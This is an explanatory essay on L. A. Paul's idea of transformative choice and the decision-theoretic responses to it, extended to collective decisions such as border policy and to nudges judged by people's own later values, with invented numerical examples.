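# L. A. Paul on collective transformative choices, policy and unknowable futures

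## Transformative choices and the limits of deliberation

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale University, wrote *Transformative Experience* (2014), about choices that change the person who makes them. She argues that people facing such a choice cannot know beforehand what its outcome would be worth to them, so they cannot follow the usual advice to picture each possible future and pick the best. Her main examples are personal, such as having a first child, joining the military or moving to a country with a very different culture. Governments and societies also make choices that may alter what people value, and how far her argument applies to these choices depends on what exactly it shows about individuals.

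### What makes an experience transformative

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, distinguishes two ways an experience can change someone. An experience is epistemically transformative if it is of a kind the person has never had before and teaches her what that kind of experience is like, which she could not have learned any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes one of her core preferences or how she defines the kind of person she is. A transformative experience, strictly speaking, does both. Paul thinks that in the important cases, finding out what a new kind of life is like changes what a person cares about. A transformative choice is a choice whether to undergo such an experience.

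Paul's best-known example comes from *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, in which the reader gets a single chance to become a vampire. Vampires are immortal, strong and elegantly dressed, but they must drink blood. Friends who had similar interests and views to the reader's have already accepted. They love it, and they say no human can understand why. The reader cannot compare the two lives, because she has experienced only one of them. She also cannot simply take her friends' word, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

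Paul argues that the choice to become a parent has the same structure. Someone who has never had a child may want to know whether life as a parent would be better than her current life. The answer depends largely on what it is like to love the particular child she would have, which she can learn only by having the child. By then she cannot reverse the choice, and she may value her career and friendships quite differently.

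According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman objected that a person who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answered that such a person may indeed know what it is like, in which case her transformation happened earlier and the birth of her own child will not be one. This answer is consistent, but it means that whether a choice is transformative depends on the history of the person making it, and reflection alone cannot establish how many prospective parents are in the position Paul describes.

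### Where the calculation fails

Decision theorists have a standard method for choosing under uncertainty. The chooser lists the acts open to her and the states the world might be in. For each act she estimates how probable each state would be and how much she would value the result, which is its utility. She multiplies each utility by its probability and adds up the products. The total is the act's expected utility:

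EU(A) = Σ p(S if A) × u(A and S)

Here A is an act and the sum runs over every state S. The rational choice is the act with the highest total.

Suppose a person's present situation is worth 50 to her. A new option has a 0.6 chance of a familiar result, worth 40, and a 0.4 chance of something she has never experienced, whose value is v. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × v, or 24 + 0.4v. This is higher than 50 only if v is greater than 65. She may have the probabilities right and still be unable to choose, because she cannot tell whether v is 20 or 120.

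Paul calls the values in such cases undefined, and illustrates the idea with a choice of breakfast in *The Transformative Experience*, a talk for the website Edge. A traveller in Thailand can have pineapple or durian. She knows she likes pineapple, but she has never eaten durian, which some people love and others find repulsive. She cannot learn how it will taste to her from descriptions such as "vanilla ice cream beside a sewer", so she cannot choose based on which taste she prefers. An uncertain value is a milder problem. A traveller who has eaten both fruits but does not know whether today's durian is ripe can assign a value to each possibility, and is missing only the probabilities.

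Calling v "undefined" might mean that v is a definite number the chooser cannot access, or that no such number exists until she has had the experience. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, reads Paul's argument in the first way and points out that it establishes nothing more. The difference determines how much of decision theory the argument threatens. Some theorists use expected utility only to grade choices from outside. On their view, a man who takes an umbrella because he copies Mary Poppins's wardrobe has chosen rationally, provided that the umbrella did in fact maximise his expected utility. An inaccessible v is a problem only for a theory that is supposed to guide deliberation, since nobody can reason from a number she does not have. Paul is concerned with guidance, so the weaker reading is enough for her purpose.

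Summaries of Paul's conclusion tend to omit a condition. In *Transformative Choice*, Paul (2015) writes that the decision to have a child cannot be rational if it rests on what the chooser thinks parenthood would be like for her. Someone who wants an heir, whatever it feels like to have one, can still weigh the options rationally. Paul recommends choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one would become. The traveller can readily order the durian on that basis, and the prospective parent can use it too, although she risks much more to satisfy her curiosity.

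### Putting probabilities on one's own values

The obvious repair is to treat ignorance of v like any other ignorance. Richard Pettigrew does this in *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015) by dividing the states of the world more finely. Where the chooser had one state, "the new thing happens", she now has several, such as "the new thing happens and its utility to her is 30" and "the new thing happens and its utility to her is 110". She can list these states without knowing what the experience is like, because utilities are just numbers, and she can gather evidence about which number is hers.

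If she gives 30 and 110 equal chances, v has an expected value of 70. The new option is then worth 24 + 28 = 52, slightly more than the status quo. But if the probability of 110 is below about 0.44, she should keep the status quo, so her choice depends heavily on her basis for assigning equal chances.

Pettigrew's later paper suggests asking people who have already had the experience. In his invented figures, 10 per cent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 per cent value it at 3, and 30 per cent value it at −12. A chooser who adopts those proportions as her own probabilities gets an expected value of −0.8. The result is slightly negative, even though seven parents in ten are glad they had children, because the other three are so unhappy.

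Paul denies that reports of this kind give the chooser a sound basis for her numbers. She allows, on Pettigrew's account, that one can divide up the states and attach probabilities to them, but she objects that all the evidence concerns other people's utilities. Someone who decides a life-defining question on this evidence hands the decision to what Paul calls "Big Data", and so has not authentically chosen, from her own point of view, the life she then has to live.

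Pettigrew's argument is stronger on this point. A chooser who consults a survey of parents is using it to predict her own response, not deferring to the majority. To test this, he supposes she learns that the people surveyed disagree with her about nearly everything else. She would then discard the survey, while someone deferring to the majority would have no reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia includes a case from Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa in which everyone who looks into a box has a good experience that none of them can describe, and it seems sensible to look.

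It can be hard in practice to know which survey to trust. Sarah Moss, whose work the Encyclopedia also describes, imagines that half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who does not know whether she will decline one does not know that her chance is one half. With transformative experiences, a person may have no way to spot the trait that puts her in the unusual group. The 0.5 in the example therefore calls for caution, though careful research can at least reduce the problem.

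Paul's other objection is harder to meet. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) she grants that expert advice does, in one sense, supply the missing value. She then asks the reader to imagine that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is content afterwards. This plentiful, unanimous evidence would support a confident prediction that the next patient will be content too, but it would still be a terrible reason to have a lobotomy. If an experience produces the attitudes that approve of it, that approval cannot serve as an independent check on whether the experience was worth having, so more data would not help.

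Pettigrew sees that changing values need separate treatment. He proposes that a chooser give each of her selves, past, present and future, a weight, and add up their valuations:

u(outcome) = β₁ × u₁(outcome) + β₂ × u₂(outcome) + … + βₙ × uₙ(outcome)

Each u is the valuation she holds at one moment of her life, and each β is the weight she gives it. Suppose that in the earlier example she has no doubt about v. The new life is worth 30 by her present values and 110 by the values she would acquire from living it. If the weights are equal, she gets 70 again, and 52 for the option as a whole. In the first repair the halves were probabilities, but here they are the authority she gives to her present self and to the person she would become, which no survey could tell her.

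Pettigrew admits that if she discounts selves whose values are far from her own, she avoids deciding by a stranger's values but also becomes parochial, and might reject parenthood merely because she does not yet think like a parent. He says the formula does little more than let us state the question precisely, which seems right. According to the Encyclopedia, Paul has since objected that the approach treats a person's future selves as third parties and assumes she can measure their satisfactions on a common scale. So the 2015 repair handles an undefined value when ignorance is the only problem, as with the durian, but in the vampire case it leaves open whose valuation v is supposed to be.

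### Possibilities missing from the list

So far, the chooser has at least known what her options might lead to, if only under a label such as "becoming a parent". Real people often know less. *Real World Problems* (2018), which Paul wrote with the Australian economist John Quiggin for the journal *Episteme*, is about how such people ought to deliberate. Norms for an ideal reasoner with all the facts are useful, but Paul and Quiggin look for norms that suit someone who has an incomplete grasp of the facts and an imperfect ability to think them through, especially when the decision is life-changing. Their central claim is that examining deliberation from the first-person perspective reveals important limits of this kind. The paper's abstract is about an "I" and a "you" who have to decide something and doesn't mention governments, so anyone who wants to apply the paper's norms to governments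 has to supply the argument.

"Uncertainty" covers several conditions here. Under risk, the chooser knows what might happen and how probable each possibility is, as when v is 30 or 110 with equal chances. Under ambiguity, she knows what might happen but cannot settle on exact probabilities. If she can say only that the chance of 110 is between 0.3 and 0.6, the new option is worth somewhere between 45.6 and 55.2, which could be more or less than the 50 she already has. Under unawareness, which is worse, her list of possibilities leaves out something that matters.

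In the worked example, Pettigrew could assign probabilities to the possible values of v because v was the unknown value of an outcome the chooser had listed. He cannot do that for an outcome she has never thought of, which has no v in her table. She also cannot tell from the table that an outcome is missing, because the probabilities of the listed outcomes already add up to one.

Quiggin had worked on this difficulty for years with another economist, Simon Grant. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, start from an idea of the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. Nobody can list every contingency before buying a house, so people reason inside a "small world", a simplified model containing only the possibilities they have thought of. Grant and Quiggin ask when this is safe, meaning when the best choice in the small world would still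 be part of the best plan for someone who could see the whole large world.

They derive two conditions that are jointly sufficient. One concerns value. Write r for the consequences the decision-maker has considered and n for those she has not. Total utility must take the form

u = u(r) + u(n) + k × u(r) × u(n)

where k is a constant, with limits on its size. In words, the unconsidered part may make everything better or worse, and it may stretch or shrink the differences between the considered results, but it may never reverse their order. The other condition concerns belief: the events she has considered must be statistically independent of those she has not. (If k is zero, she can do without the independence.) One of Grant and Quiggin's sample decisions is whether to buy flood insurance for a house in Houston. A buyer to whom it has never occurred that the hurricane that floods the house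 might also bankrupt the insurer falls foul of both conditions, since the bankruptcy is likeliest in just the storm she is insuring against, and it makes the policy worthless.

Grant and Quiggin themselves call the conditions "quite stringent". Transformative experiences look like a natural way to violate them, although the 2008 paper does not discuss such experiences. Pettigrew's prospective adopter values time with friends above time with family, but adopting would reverse that preference. If she has not foreseen the change, her small world omits something that reverses the order of the results inside it.

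In the logic Grant and Quiggin use, she cannot know with certainty that something is missing, but she can infer it from experience. In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012), they argue that a person whose past plans have repeatedly run into things she had not thought of has good reason to suspect that her present plan will too. They build on the same inference in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), where they interpret the principle as a rule of thumb for people who face the possibility of nasty surprises.

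### Planning to become more aware

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree with Paul that transformative experience radically changes what a person can grasp. They identify this change as awareness growth, the discovery of possibilities that were not on one's list before. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness she did not know existed, in which she can still function reasonably well. Or she may discover that how sociable her child is affects how much she enjoys other people's company, a factor she had never thought to consider. Against Paul, Steele and Stefánsson argue that a person who expects her awareness to grow can still choose rationally in more or less the ordinary way, because if she can suspect that her list of possibilities is incomplete, she can include that suspicion in the list.

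They add a column headed "??" to the decision table for whatever the chooser has failed to specify. Suppose the person in the example now assigns a probability of 0.6 to the familiar result, as before, 0.3 to the new experience as she conceives of it, and 0.1 to the "??" column. If the new experience as she conceives of it has an expected value of 70 and the "??" column has a value of c, the option is worth 24 + 21 + 0.1c. It beats the status quo only if c is above 50.

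To find c, she should ask how someone exactly like her, except more aware, would judge the outcome. She will seldom know for sure, so she takes the average of the judgements she thinks possible, weighting each by its probability:

v(outcome) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(outcome)

Each v⁺ is a valuation she might hold once her awareness has grown. If she thinks her more aware self is equally likely to value the catch-all at 30 or at 80, then c is 55, the option is worth 50.5, and she should take it. Similar past decisions can provide evidence for such estimates. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Grant and Quiggin draw a pessimistic lesson from environmental interventions, where "the unexpected is always bad". On that assumption c would presumably fall below 50, and she should stay put. Steele and Stefánsson think the lesson should vary with the kind of decision, and that surprises in a change of career,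 for instance, may be moderately good as well as moderately bad.

This does show that people can still deliberate when there is a gap in the list. But the result can depend heavily on which comparison they choose. In the example, a column with a probability of only one tenth decides the matter, and its contents depend on which past decisions the chooser counts as similar. Many past decisions could count as similar to a career change, but the induction is weaker for choices with less precedent.

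The reply is also less opposed to Paul than it first appears. Steele and Stefánsson take her to hold that nobody can choose rationally when an option might be transformative, but her claim is about choices that depend on what the experience would be like. They recognise that valuing the catch-all for the sake of discovery is close to Paul's own proposal, but dismiss it as a last resort because it reduces everything unknown about the future to the chooser's surprise at her own attitudes. Yet their averaging formula applies only if the chooser is certain that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change, and expects her probabilities for the events in the table to stay the same. In a footnote they allow that, strictly speaking, her present value for an outcome may remain undefined even though her later, more aware value is not.

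Core preferences change in a transformative experience, so the first of those terms fails in the cases Paul cares about most. For these cases, Steele and Stefánsson advise deferring only to future selves who would be more enlightened. A prospective vampire who follows this advice still has to decide whether her friends are now enthusiastic about blood because they understand something she can't, or just because the bite changed their tastes.

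## Whether a group or a society can be transformed

In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2019), Jeff Sebo and Paul argue that a country that opens its borders faces the same kind of problem as the prospective vampire. The country's case is more complicated because the vampire chooses for herself and lives with the result, while a country's citizens disagree with one another before the decision, and many of the people who will live with it have not yet arrived or been born. Sebo is a philosopher at New York University, and the chapter is about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good possible.

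Effective altruists make a good test case because many of them estimate the costs and benefits of each option and pick the one with the highest expected utility. They also try to be impartial, so when equally informed and rational people disagree with them, they seriously consider that they may be wrong. Sebo and Paul think transformative experiences cause problems for both habits, in groups as well as in individuals.

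### From individuals to groups

The argument about groups has four steps:

1. A group can have beliefs, values and preferences.
2. Some of a group's decisions may change these in ways its members find hard to anticipate, so that the group wants different things before and after.
3. When an individual faces a decision like that, cost-benefit analysis and impartiality both run into difficulty.
4. So groups run into the same difficulties, to the extent that they think and act as groups.

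The first step does not require a group to be conscious in the way individuals are, and Sebo and Paul allow that groups may not be. A group can still adopt a value directly, by endorsing a statement of what it believes or puts first, as a company does when it publishes its priorities. It can also adopt one indirectly, through actions that make sense in light of that value. A household that has never discussed tidiness but washes up every night values tidiness in this sense. This modest idea of a group's mind is hard to object to, since people often say that a company prefers growth to profit without supposing that the company feels anything.

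For the second step, Sebo and Paul give cases of increasing size. Flatmates may consider a new roommate or a new chore system. An organisation may consider hiring someone or dividing its work differently. Effective altruists may want to redistribute power within their movement, and citizens may campaign for open borders or for a different distribution of benefits and burdens. Any of these changes could alter what the group cares about, and the later group might disagree with the earlier one about whether the change was a good idea.

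The third step rests on Paul's idea of undefined value. Sebo and Paul add that some of the chooser's ignorance is permanent. Someone who becomes a parent learns what that life is like, but she still cannot assign a value to the lives she gave up. Similarly, after thirty years of open borders, a country's citizens would know a good deal about that policy but very little about how those years would have gone without it.

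Switching to another method, such as always erring on the side of caution, does not easily solve the problem either. Sebo and Paul point out that to justify the switch, effective altruists would need evidence that caution does more good than calculation in unfamiliar situations, and that evidence is missing too.

Sebo and Paul qualify the fourth step. They say that a household thinks and acts collectively in a very different sense from a society, and that the right approach for a small group may be wrong for a large one. They claim that groups and individuals face similar questions, but leave open whether the answers are similar.

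### Whose preferences count

Suppose most citizens of a country now want its borders closed, but would want them open after living with open borders for a generation. On what Sebo and Paul call the ex ante privilege view, the country should decide by its present preferences alone. Citizens may still use the predicted change as information, by asking whether they would be glad to have the later preferences or whether the change would endanger their present plans. If they reject the later preferences and see no threat in them, they should give those preferences no further weight. This view fits standard decision theory and lets people act only on preferences they identify with.

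The equal weight view gives present and expected future preferences the same authority. Pettigrew assigns a weight, β, to each of a person's successive selves. The equal weight view makes every β equal, while the ex ante privilege view sets the present β at one and all the others at zero. The equal weight view may require people to act partly on preferences they find alien. For example, an effective altruist might have to defer to a future self who has given up effective altruism.

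Sebo and Paul argue that if people expect to be at least as informed and rational later as they are now, it seems arbitrary to favour what they want now over what they will want later, so both should get equal weight. The argument depends heavily on that condition. In their main example, an effective altruist considers working in finance so that she can donate most of her salary. She might later decide to keep more of the money, and she wonders whether she would then be responding to good arguments or rationalising selfishness picked up from her colleagues. A country that expects its values to change faces the same question and may be no better able to answer it.

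Sebo and Paul describe a narrow and a wide answer to each of three questions facing anyone who gives future preferences some weight. The first is which possible futures to consider. On the narrow view, a country judges each policy by the preferences that policy would produce. On the wide view, it judges every policy by the preferences that any of the available policies would produce. The second question is whether to include only the preferences of the country's own people or also those of other nations and generations. The third is which preferences deserve weight. Citizens who use their current values to decide this risk bias, but if they set all their values aside, it is unclear how they could evaluate anything.

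Narrow answers keep deliberation simple, while wide answers guard against bias, so Sebo and Paul expect an effective altruist to answer all three questions the same way, probably the wide way. They also think that the narrow answer to the first question can make a person's preferences circular. For example, someone might prefer to be a lawyer if they were an academic, a banker if they were a lawyer, and an academic if they were a banker, so whichever career they chose, they would then prefer another.

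The example also applies to a country choosing between open borders, quotas and closed borders. In the invented figures below, each of the first three columns shows how the public that would grow up under one policy would value all three policies.

| Policy | Public formed by open borders | Public formed by quotas | Public formed by closed borders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open borders | 8 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
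| Quotas | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Closed borders | 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

People raised with open borders would prefer quotas, people raised with quotas would prefer closed borders, and people raised with closed borders would prefer open ones. So whichever policy the government chooses, the people raised under it will wish it had chosen a different one.

Sebo and Paul say that the wide view avoids this paradox, but it does so only if the three publics' values can be compared on a common scale. If the publics simply voted, the circle would return, with quotas beating open borders, closed borders beating quotas, and open borders beating closed borders, each by two to one. Adding up their scores favors open borders, but the totals make sense only if a 10 means the same to each public. If it does, the narrow view also gives an answer, because the public formed by open borders values its own policy at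 8, while the other two value theirs at 6 and 4. The common scale therefore resolves the circle under either view, and Paul has objected to assuming such a scale even for the successive selves of one person.

### Caution and boldness

Sebo and Paul do not choose between these views. They think every group has to manage a tension between caution and adventurousness. A cautious society considers only options it can imagine and judges them only by values it already endorses. It can reason fairly accurately and authentically, but it may never consider the policy that would do the most good. A more adventurous society considers everything and gives weight to many outlooks, but it may end up pursuing what they call "a deeply odd set of personal and societal goals", whose outcomes it can neither imagine nor endorse. They advise looking at each case carefully, since people can easily slip into one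 approach or the other without noticing how much it commits them to.

Caution also tends to favour whatever a society already does. Sebo and Paul observe that options close to the status quo are easier to imagine, but this ease comes from the citizens' experience and is little evidence of the options' merits. In a country that had always had open borders, closing them would be harder to imagine than keeping them open. Two equally cautious countries could therefore reject each other's border policies for the same reason, and at least one of them might be missing a better policy.

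### What a group cannot know beforehand

The third step of the argument depends on an explanation that seems to apply only to individuals. Sebo and Paul say that a person cannot accurately value parenthood because she cannot imagine what it is like, just as someone who has never seen colour cannot imagine red. If there is nothing it is like to be a household or a country, this cannot be why either one fails to value an outcome. The second step refers only to changes that are "difficult to anticipate", but many things, such as next year's oil price, are difficult to anticipate without having an undefined value.

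Paul's earlier work makes the gap more noticeable, because in 2015 she explained transformative experience in terms of "radical first-personal epistemic and self change", and it is not obvious that a country has a first-person point of view. In the abstract of her replies to Pettigrew, Elizabeth Barnes and John Campbell, from the same year, she lists "collective minds" among her topics, but she does not say there whether such a mind can be transformed.

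Sebo and Paul could reply that the members of a group have experiences even if the group does not. How good open borders would be for a country depends partly on what life there would be like for its residents, who may be no more able to imagine this than a childless person is to imagine parenthood. That is a fair point, but a government can make better use of statistics than its citizens can. The woman in Sarah Moss's childbirth example did not know whether the overall figure of one half applied to her. A health ministry that cares equally about all mothers needs to know only how many of them will find childbirth miraculous, not which ones. The problem returns when a decision changes a whole society at once, because the relevant evidence is then about other societies, which are few and may differ from this one in ways that matter.

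Another reply relies less on consciousness. Sebo and Paul point out that an epistemically transformative experience also enables people to imagine, recognise and model new possibilities. A group can gain something like this ability without feeling anything. A firm that lets its staff work from home may discover a kind of conflict it had no name for, and start to plan around it. Steele and Stefánsson would call this awareness growth. It seems to be a form of collective learning, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Paul's, because a well-run firm might have worked out beforehand that the conflict would arise, whereas no one can learn what red is like without seeing it.

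Governments also often decide on grounds that have little to do with what an outcome would be like to live through. Like Paul's would-be parent who simply wants an heir, a ministry that opens the border to fill nursing vacancies can do its cost-benefit analysis without imagining anyone's new life. But the policy might change what the public wants, and the ministry would still have to decide whether to go by the old preferences or the new ones. So the problem about impartiality carries over to groups better than the problem about cost-benefit analysis does.

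### Changing selves or changing members

A group's preferences can change without anybody changing their mind. Suppose three people share a flat, and two like quiet evenings while the third likes parties. Two more party-lovers move in. The household now prefers parties by three to two, although nobody has had a transformative experience. The original three could have predicted this by asking the newcomers what they liked. If a chore system gradually led the existing flatmates to keep score of favours, that would be much closer to what Paul has in mind. Opening a country's borders would probably change its preferences in both ways, since newcomers bring their own preferences and may also affect those of the people already there. Over a few generations, deaths and births would replace everyone who took part in the decision.

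A woman who regrets having become a parent suffers from a risk she took herself, but if a majority changes the border policy and a minority or a later generation suffers for it, some people have harmed others. The second case looks more like an ordinary political conflict, which has ordinary remedies such as votes, rights and compensation.

In *The Paradox of Empathy*, Paul (2021) treats a person as a chain of selves, each defined by its core preferences and values, so that when a core preference changes, a new self replaces the old one. If so, even within a single life, one self makes choices that another has to live with, and the difference between a person and a country starts to look like a matter of degree. But the old and new selves are still parts of one person, who keeps most of her memories and commitments, whereas a citizen who loses a vote has no comparable relation to the people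 who won it.

Sebo and Paul have a different answer for anyone who is thoroughly impartial. On the wide view, a chooser has no theoretical reason to favour her own future preferences over those of strangers, though she may have a practical reason to do so, because her plans need her future self's cooperation. It then matters little whether a conflict is between one person's selves or between different people. This answer is consistent, but it makes transformation less important. Sebo and Paul accept that, on this view, the preferences of one's future self raise no special question, only the general one of how many other people's preferences to count.

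They also mention that prudence, morality or justice might require people to give their future selves a say, but they set this aside because effective altruists tend to care more about doing the most good overall. A state can't set it aside so easily, since one of a constitution's main purposes is to decide who gets a say. Paul's advice to individuals also fits a state badly. A person can reasonably choose parenthood partly to discover who she would become, but a government that reformed its borders out of curiosity would be experimenting on other people.

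### The risk of understanding other outlooks

A society has to find out what other people's preferences are before it can give weight to them. Paul thinks the natural way to do this is through empathy, by imagining what it is like to be the other person. Someone who does this can judge whether the other person's experience supports what that person says about it. In one of Paul's examples, an Israeli who finds Palestinian beliefs about the West Bank alien might come to understand them through empathy and then change her mind about some of her government's policies. Paul also gives a moral reason for empathy, since people with power over others make better-informed decisions if they understand them.

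Imagining another outlook may change the person who imagines it. Paul illustrates this with a new version of Ulysses and the Sirens. In the familiar story, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will temporarily derange him, so he has himself tied to the mast. In Paul's version, people disagree about whether the song does any harm. Those who have heard it call it beautiful and deeply meaningful, while those who have not think the listeners have lost their judgement, and there is no neutral party to ask. Ulysses cannot settle the matter by imagining the song, because imagining it accurately would change him. He fears what Paul calls mental corruption, in which he would come to assess evidence in a way that he now rejects and would no longer see anything wrong with it.

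Paul finds two paradoxes here. A commitment to truth requires people to be open to new evidence, and a commitment to compassion requires them to be open to changing their moral judgements, but this openness could alter the standards they use to assess evidence or make those judgements. She applies the idea to a religious sceptic who refuses to attend church or read scripture with an open mind. He worries that he would come to see evidence for God where he now sees none because his standards had changed, not because he had found evidence that met his present ones. Paul argues that his refusal can be rational, even though it looks like intolerance.

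The paper is about individual minds, but its argument also makes the wide view harder for a society to put into practice. In her 2019 replies to critics, Paul doubted that imagination can get anyone over the "epistemic wall" between observing an experience and having it. If she is right, a society that tries to weigh very different outlooks will misunderstand some of them. It can partly make up for this by doing as Paul recommends and giving more credence to the testimony of people who hold those outlooks. If the society does come to understand them, it may no longer be judging by the values it started with.

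A society could limit the danger by having only some of its members listen, as Ulysses did when he blocked his crew's ears. This protects the rest only until the listeners return and argue for what they heard.

Almost anyone can also use the sceptic's defence, since a badly mistaken group can describe its opponents' outlook as corrupting just as easily as a group that is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects highly polarised politics with a breakdown in people's ability to adopt one another's perspective. Paul's argument implies that some of these people might be rational not to try. Voters on both sides who refuse to imagine the other's point of view because they fear how it would change them may be reasoning as well as the sceptic does.

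## Judging policies that change what people value

Governments steer people's choices in small ways, for example by enrolling workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the name "nudges" for policies that make people more likely to choose one option without forbidding the others or making them much more costly. They accept that nudges are paternalistic, so in *Nudge* (2008) they proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This test is hard to apply when the nudge changes the people who do the judging, and Paul and Sunstein have written about such cases together.

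### Asking people afterwards

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a satnav, which has better information about the route than the driver but lets her choose the destination. In many cases it is easy to tell whether a nudge makes people better off by their own judgment. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so his doctor sends him text messages, which he welcomes. Ted has been trying to give up smoking and finally succeeds when the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. Both men wanted the outcome before the nudge and still want it afterwards, so their judgment is the same at either time.

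Mary's case is harder. A default rule puts her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. She had no preference before she was enrolled, and she would have liked an expensive plan with broad cover just as much if the rule had put her in that one. Sunstein concludes that the test can rule out a plan Mary would come to dislike, but can't settle which of these two is better for her. To choose between them, a government has to look directly at her welfare or find out what well-informed people pick for themselves. He is also uneasy about relying on approval that the policy itself produced, and quotes the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

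As *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes it, the test is what people would say after the nudge if they had all the evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no biases. Applying it requires a view about what counts as a bias. Suppose a nudge gets someone to raise her monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether she would be glad of it under those conditions may depend on whether it is irrational to care very little about her retired self, and experts disagree about that. Pettigrew thinks a government should nearly always go by the person's own idea of rationality. But removing biases does not help with Mary, since she need not be making a mistake in either case.

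### Content either way

Choosing a health plan is unlikely to change who a person is, but some legal interventions lead to transformative experiences. Paul and Sunstein (2025) consider such interventions in *As Judged by Themselves*, an essay in the *UC Law Journal*. They see why liberals would give people's own judgements the final say, since this respects those judgements and people may be uniquely placed to know whether a choice was good for them. But they argue that this test is "indeterminate" for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever option they chose.

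Suppose a government has to set a default for new parents. Policy A gives them a short leave followed by a nursery place, and policy B gives them three years' leave at home. Parents may switch, but few do, and over time they come to value the life they have. These invented figures show how a typical parent rates the two policies:

| When she is asked | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either policy | 6 | 4 |
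| After living under A | 8 | 3 |
| After living under B | 3 | 9 |

Parents living under A are glad to have A, and parents living under B are glad to have B, so both policies pass. The 9 counts for no more than the 8, because passing depends only on whether people think themselves better off.

Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfarist criteria, which look at how well people's lives go, might resolve the indeterminacy. They add that incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for comparing different goods, raises serious questions. If A gives parents better careers and B gives them more time with their children, someone has to weigh one against the other, and parents living under A would probably weigh them differently from parents living under B. An official could settle this by choosing a measure of welfare, but the test was supposed to stop policies from resting on officials' own ideas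 of what is good for people.

The essay's full title also mentions testimony, whose role Paul and Sunstein do not explain in their abstract. The example suggests one reason testimony matters. If a ministry consulted parents in a country with policy A, they would say A was better, while parents in a country with policy B would recommend B. Both groups would be honest, but each would have lived under only one policy.

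Readers disagree about whether Paul and Sunstein accept people's later approval as a test of whether a nudge made them better off. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, read a 2019 paper by Paul and Sunstein as arguing that a nudge promotes people's welfare so long as they assent to it afterwards. Pettigrew reads the same paper as a warning that the test often goes wrong when a nudge changes people's values. He quotes the paper's definition of the test, which is whether people "deem themselves to be better off ex post as a result", but that definition does not show whether Paul and Sunstein endorse the test. Pettigrew's reading fits their 2025 essay better, since they say there that approval cannot always decide between policies. But their objection is that the test gives no unique answer, which differs from Pettigrew's objection that it gives wrong ones.

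Fabian and Dold's objection is a good one, whoever holds the view they attack. They discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, which reduces waste and leaves the customers as satisfied as before. The proposal rests on the assumption that large plates bias people towards taking too much. But people may also judge from the size of a plate how much it is normal to eat. If so, the small plates might introduce a bias of their own, and we couldn't detect it from the customers' satisfaction.

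Fabian and Dold would rely instead on "agentic" preferences, which people form by trying out an idea of who they want to be and noticing how it feels. A would-be astronaut who skips the gym but loves her astrochemistry course may learn she would rather do research. This approach sounds sensible for careers, which people can usually try in small steps, but much less so for parenthood.

### Weighing earlier and later values

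An obvious repair is to apply the test both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew thinks this is on the right track, but he gives a case where it seems to fail. Someone without children values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she became a parent, those values would fall to 12 and 8. She would prefer parenthood both before and after, so a nudge towards it would pass the test both times, yet it would take her from a life she values at 120 to one she would value at 12.

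Pettigrew therefore keeps the two times but changes the values the test uses. At each time he applies his weighted sum of her selves' valuations, counting only the selves who would exist in the outcome being scored. If she gives three quarters of the weight to her present self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Life without children would leave her values unchanged, so it still scores 120, and the government should not nudge her.

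In the parental leave example, let w be the weight given to the values a parent has before the policy, and 1 − w the weight given to the values she would have after living under it.

score(A) = 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

score(B) = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

A scores higher only when w is more than one third. Under the equal weight view, which sets w at one half, A wins 7 to 6.5. The two ratings of 3 don't affect either score, because they come from parents living under the other policy.

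The nudge also has to pass the test afterwards, when the weights may have changed. Suppose a parent always gives three quarters of the weight to her values at the time. Beforehand, w is ¾ and A scores higher, 6.5 to 5.25. After she has lived under A, w is only ¼ and B scores higher, 7.75 to 7.5. So a nudge towards A fails afterwards, and a nudge towards B fails beforehand. Both policies passed Sunstein's test, but neither now passes Pettigrew's. The government has to set some default, so it can't respond to this result by leaving parents alone.

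A lot therefore depends on the weights, which Pettigrew says should be the person's own. He argues that she owes some weight to each of her selves, because her present self is choosing for them all. A self with abhorrent values can forfeit this weight, so someone who now thinks eating meat is deeply wrong may ignore the past self who valued it. She may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self whom the decision will affect most. Beyond these obligations, she may favour the selves she identifies with, but need not. These rules don't settle whether w is above or below one third, and two parents could reasonably disagree.

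A government would have to infer people's weights from their statements and past choices, but many people will never have set any. For those people, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that they would set weights favouring it, both before and after the nudge. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he compares to putting party propaganda in schools.

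The comparison across selves has less support. It needs the common scale that Paul objects to. Pettigrew assumes that utilities measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, but this does not supply a common scale. Suppose parents living under B give more generous marks, so that their 9 is worth 7 on everyone else's scale. B then scores 7 − 3w, and A scores higher whatever the weights.

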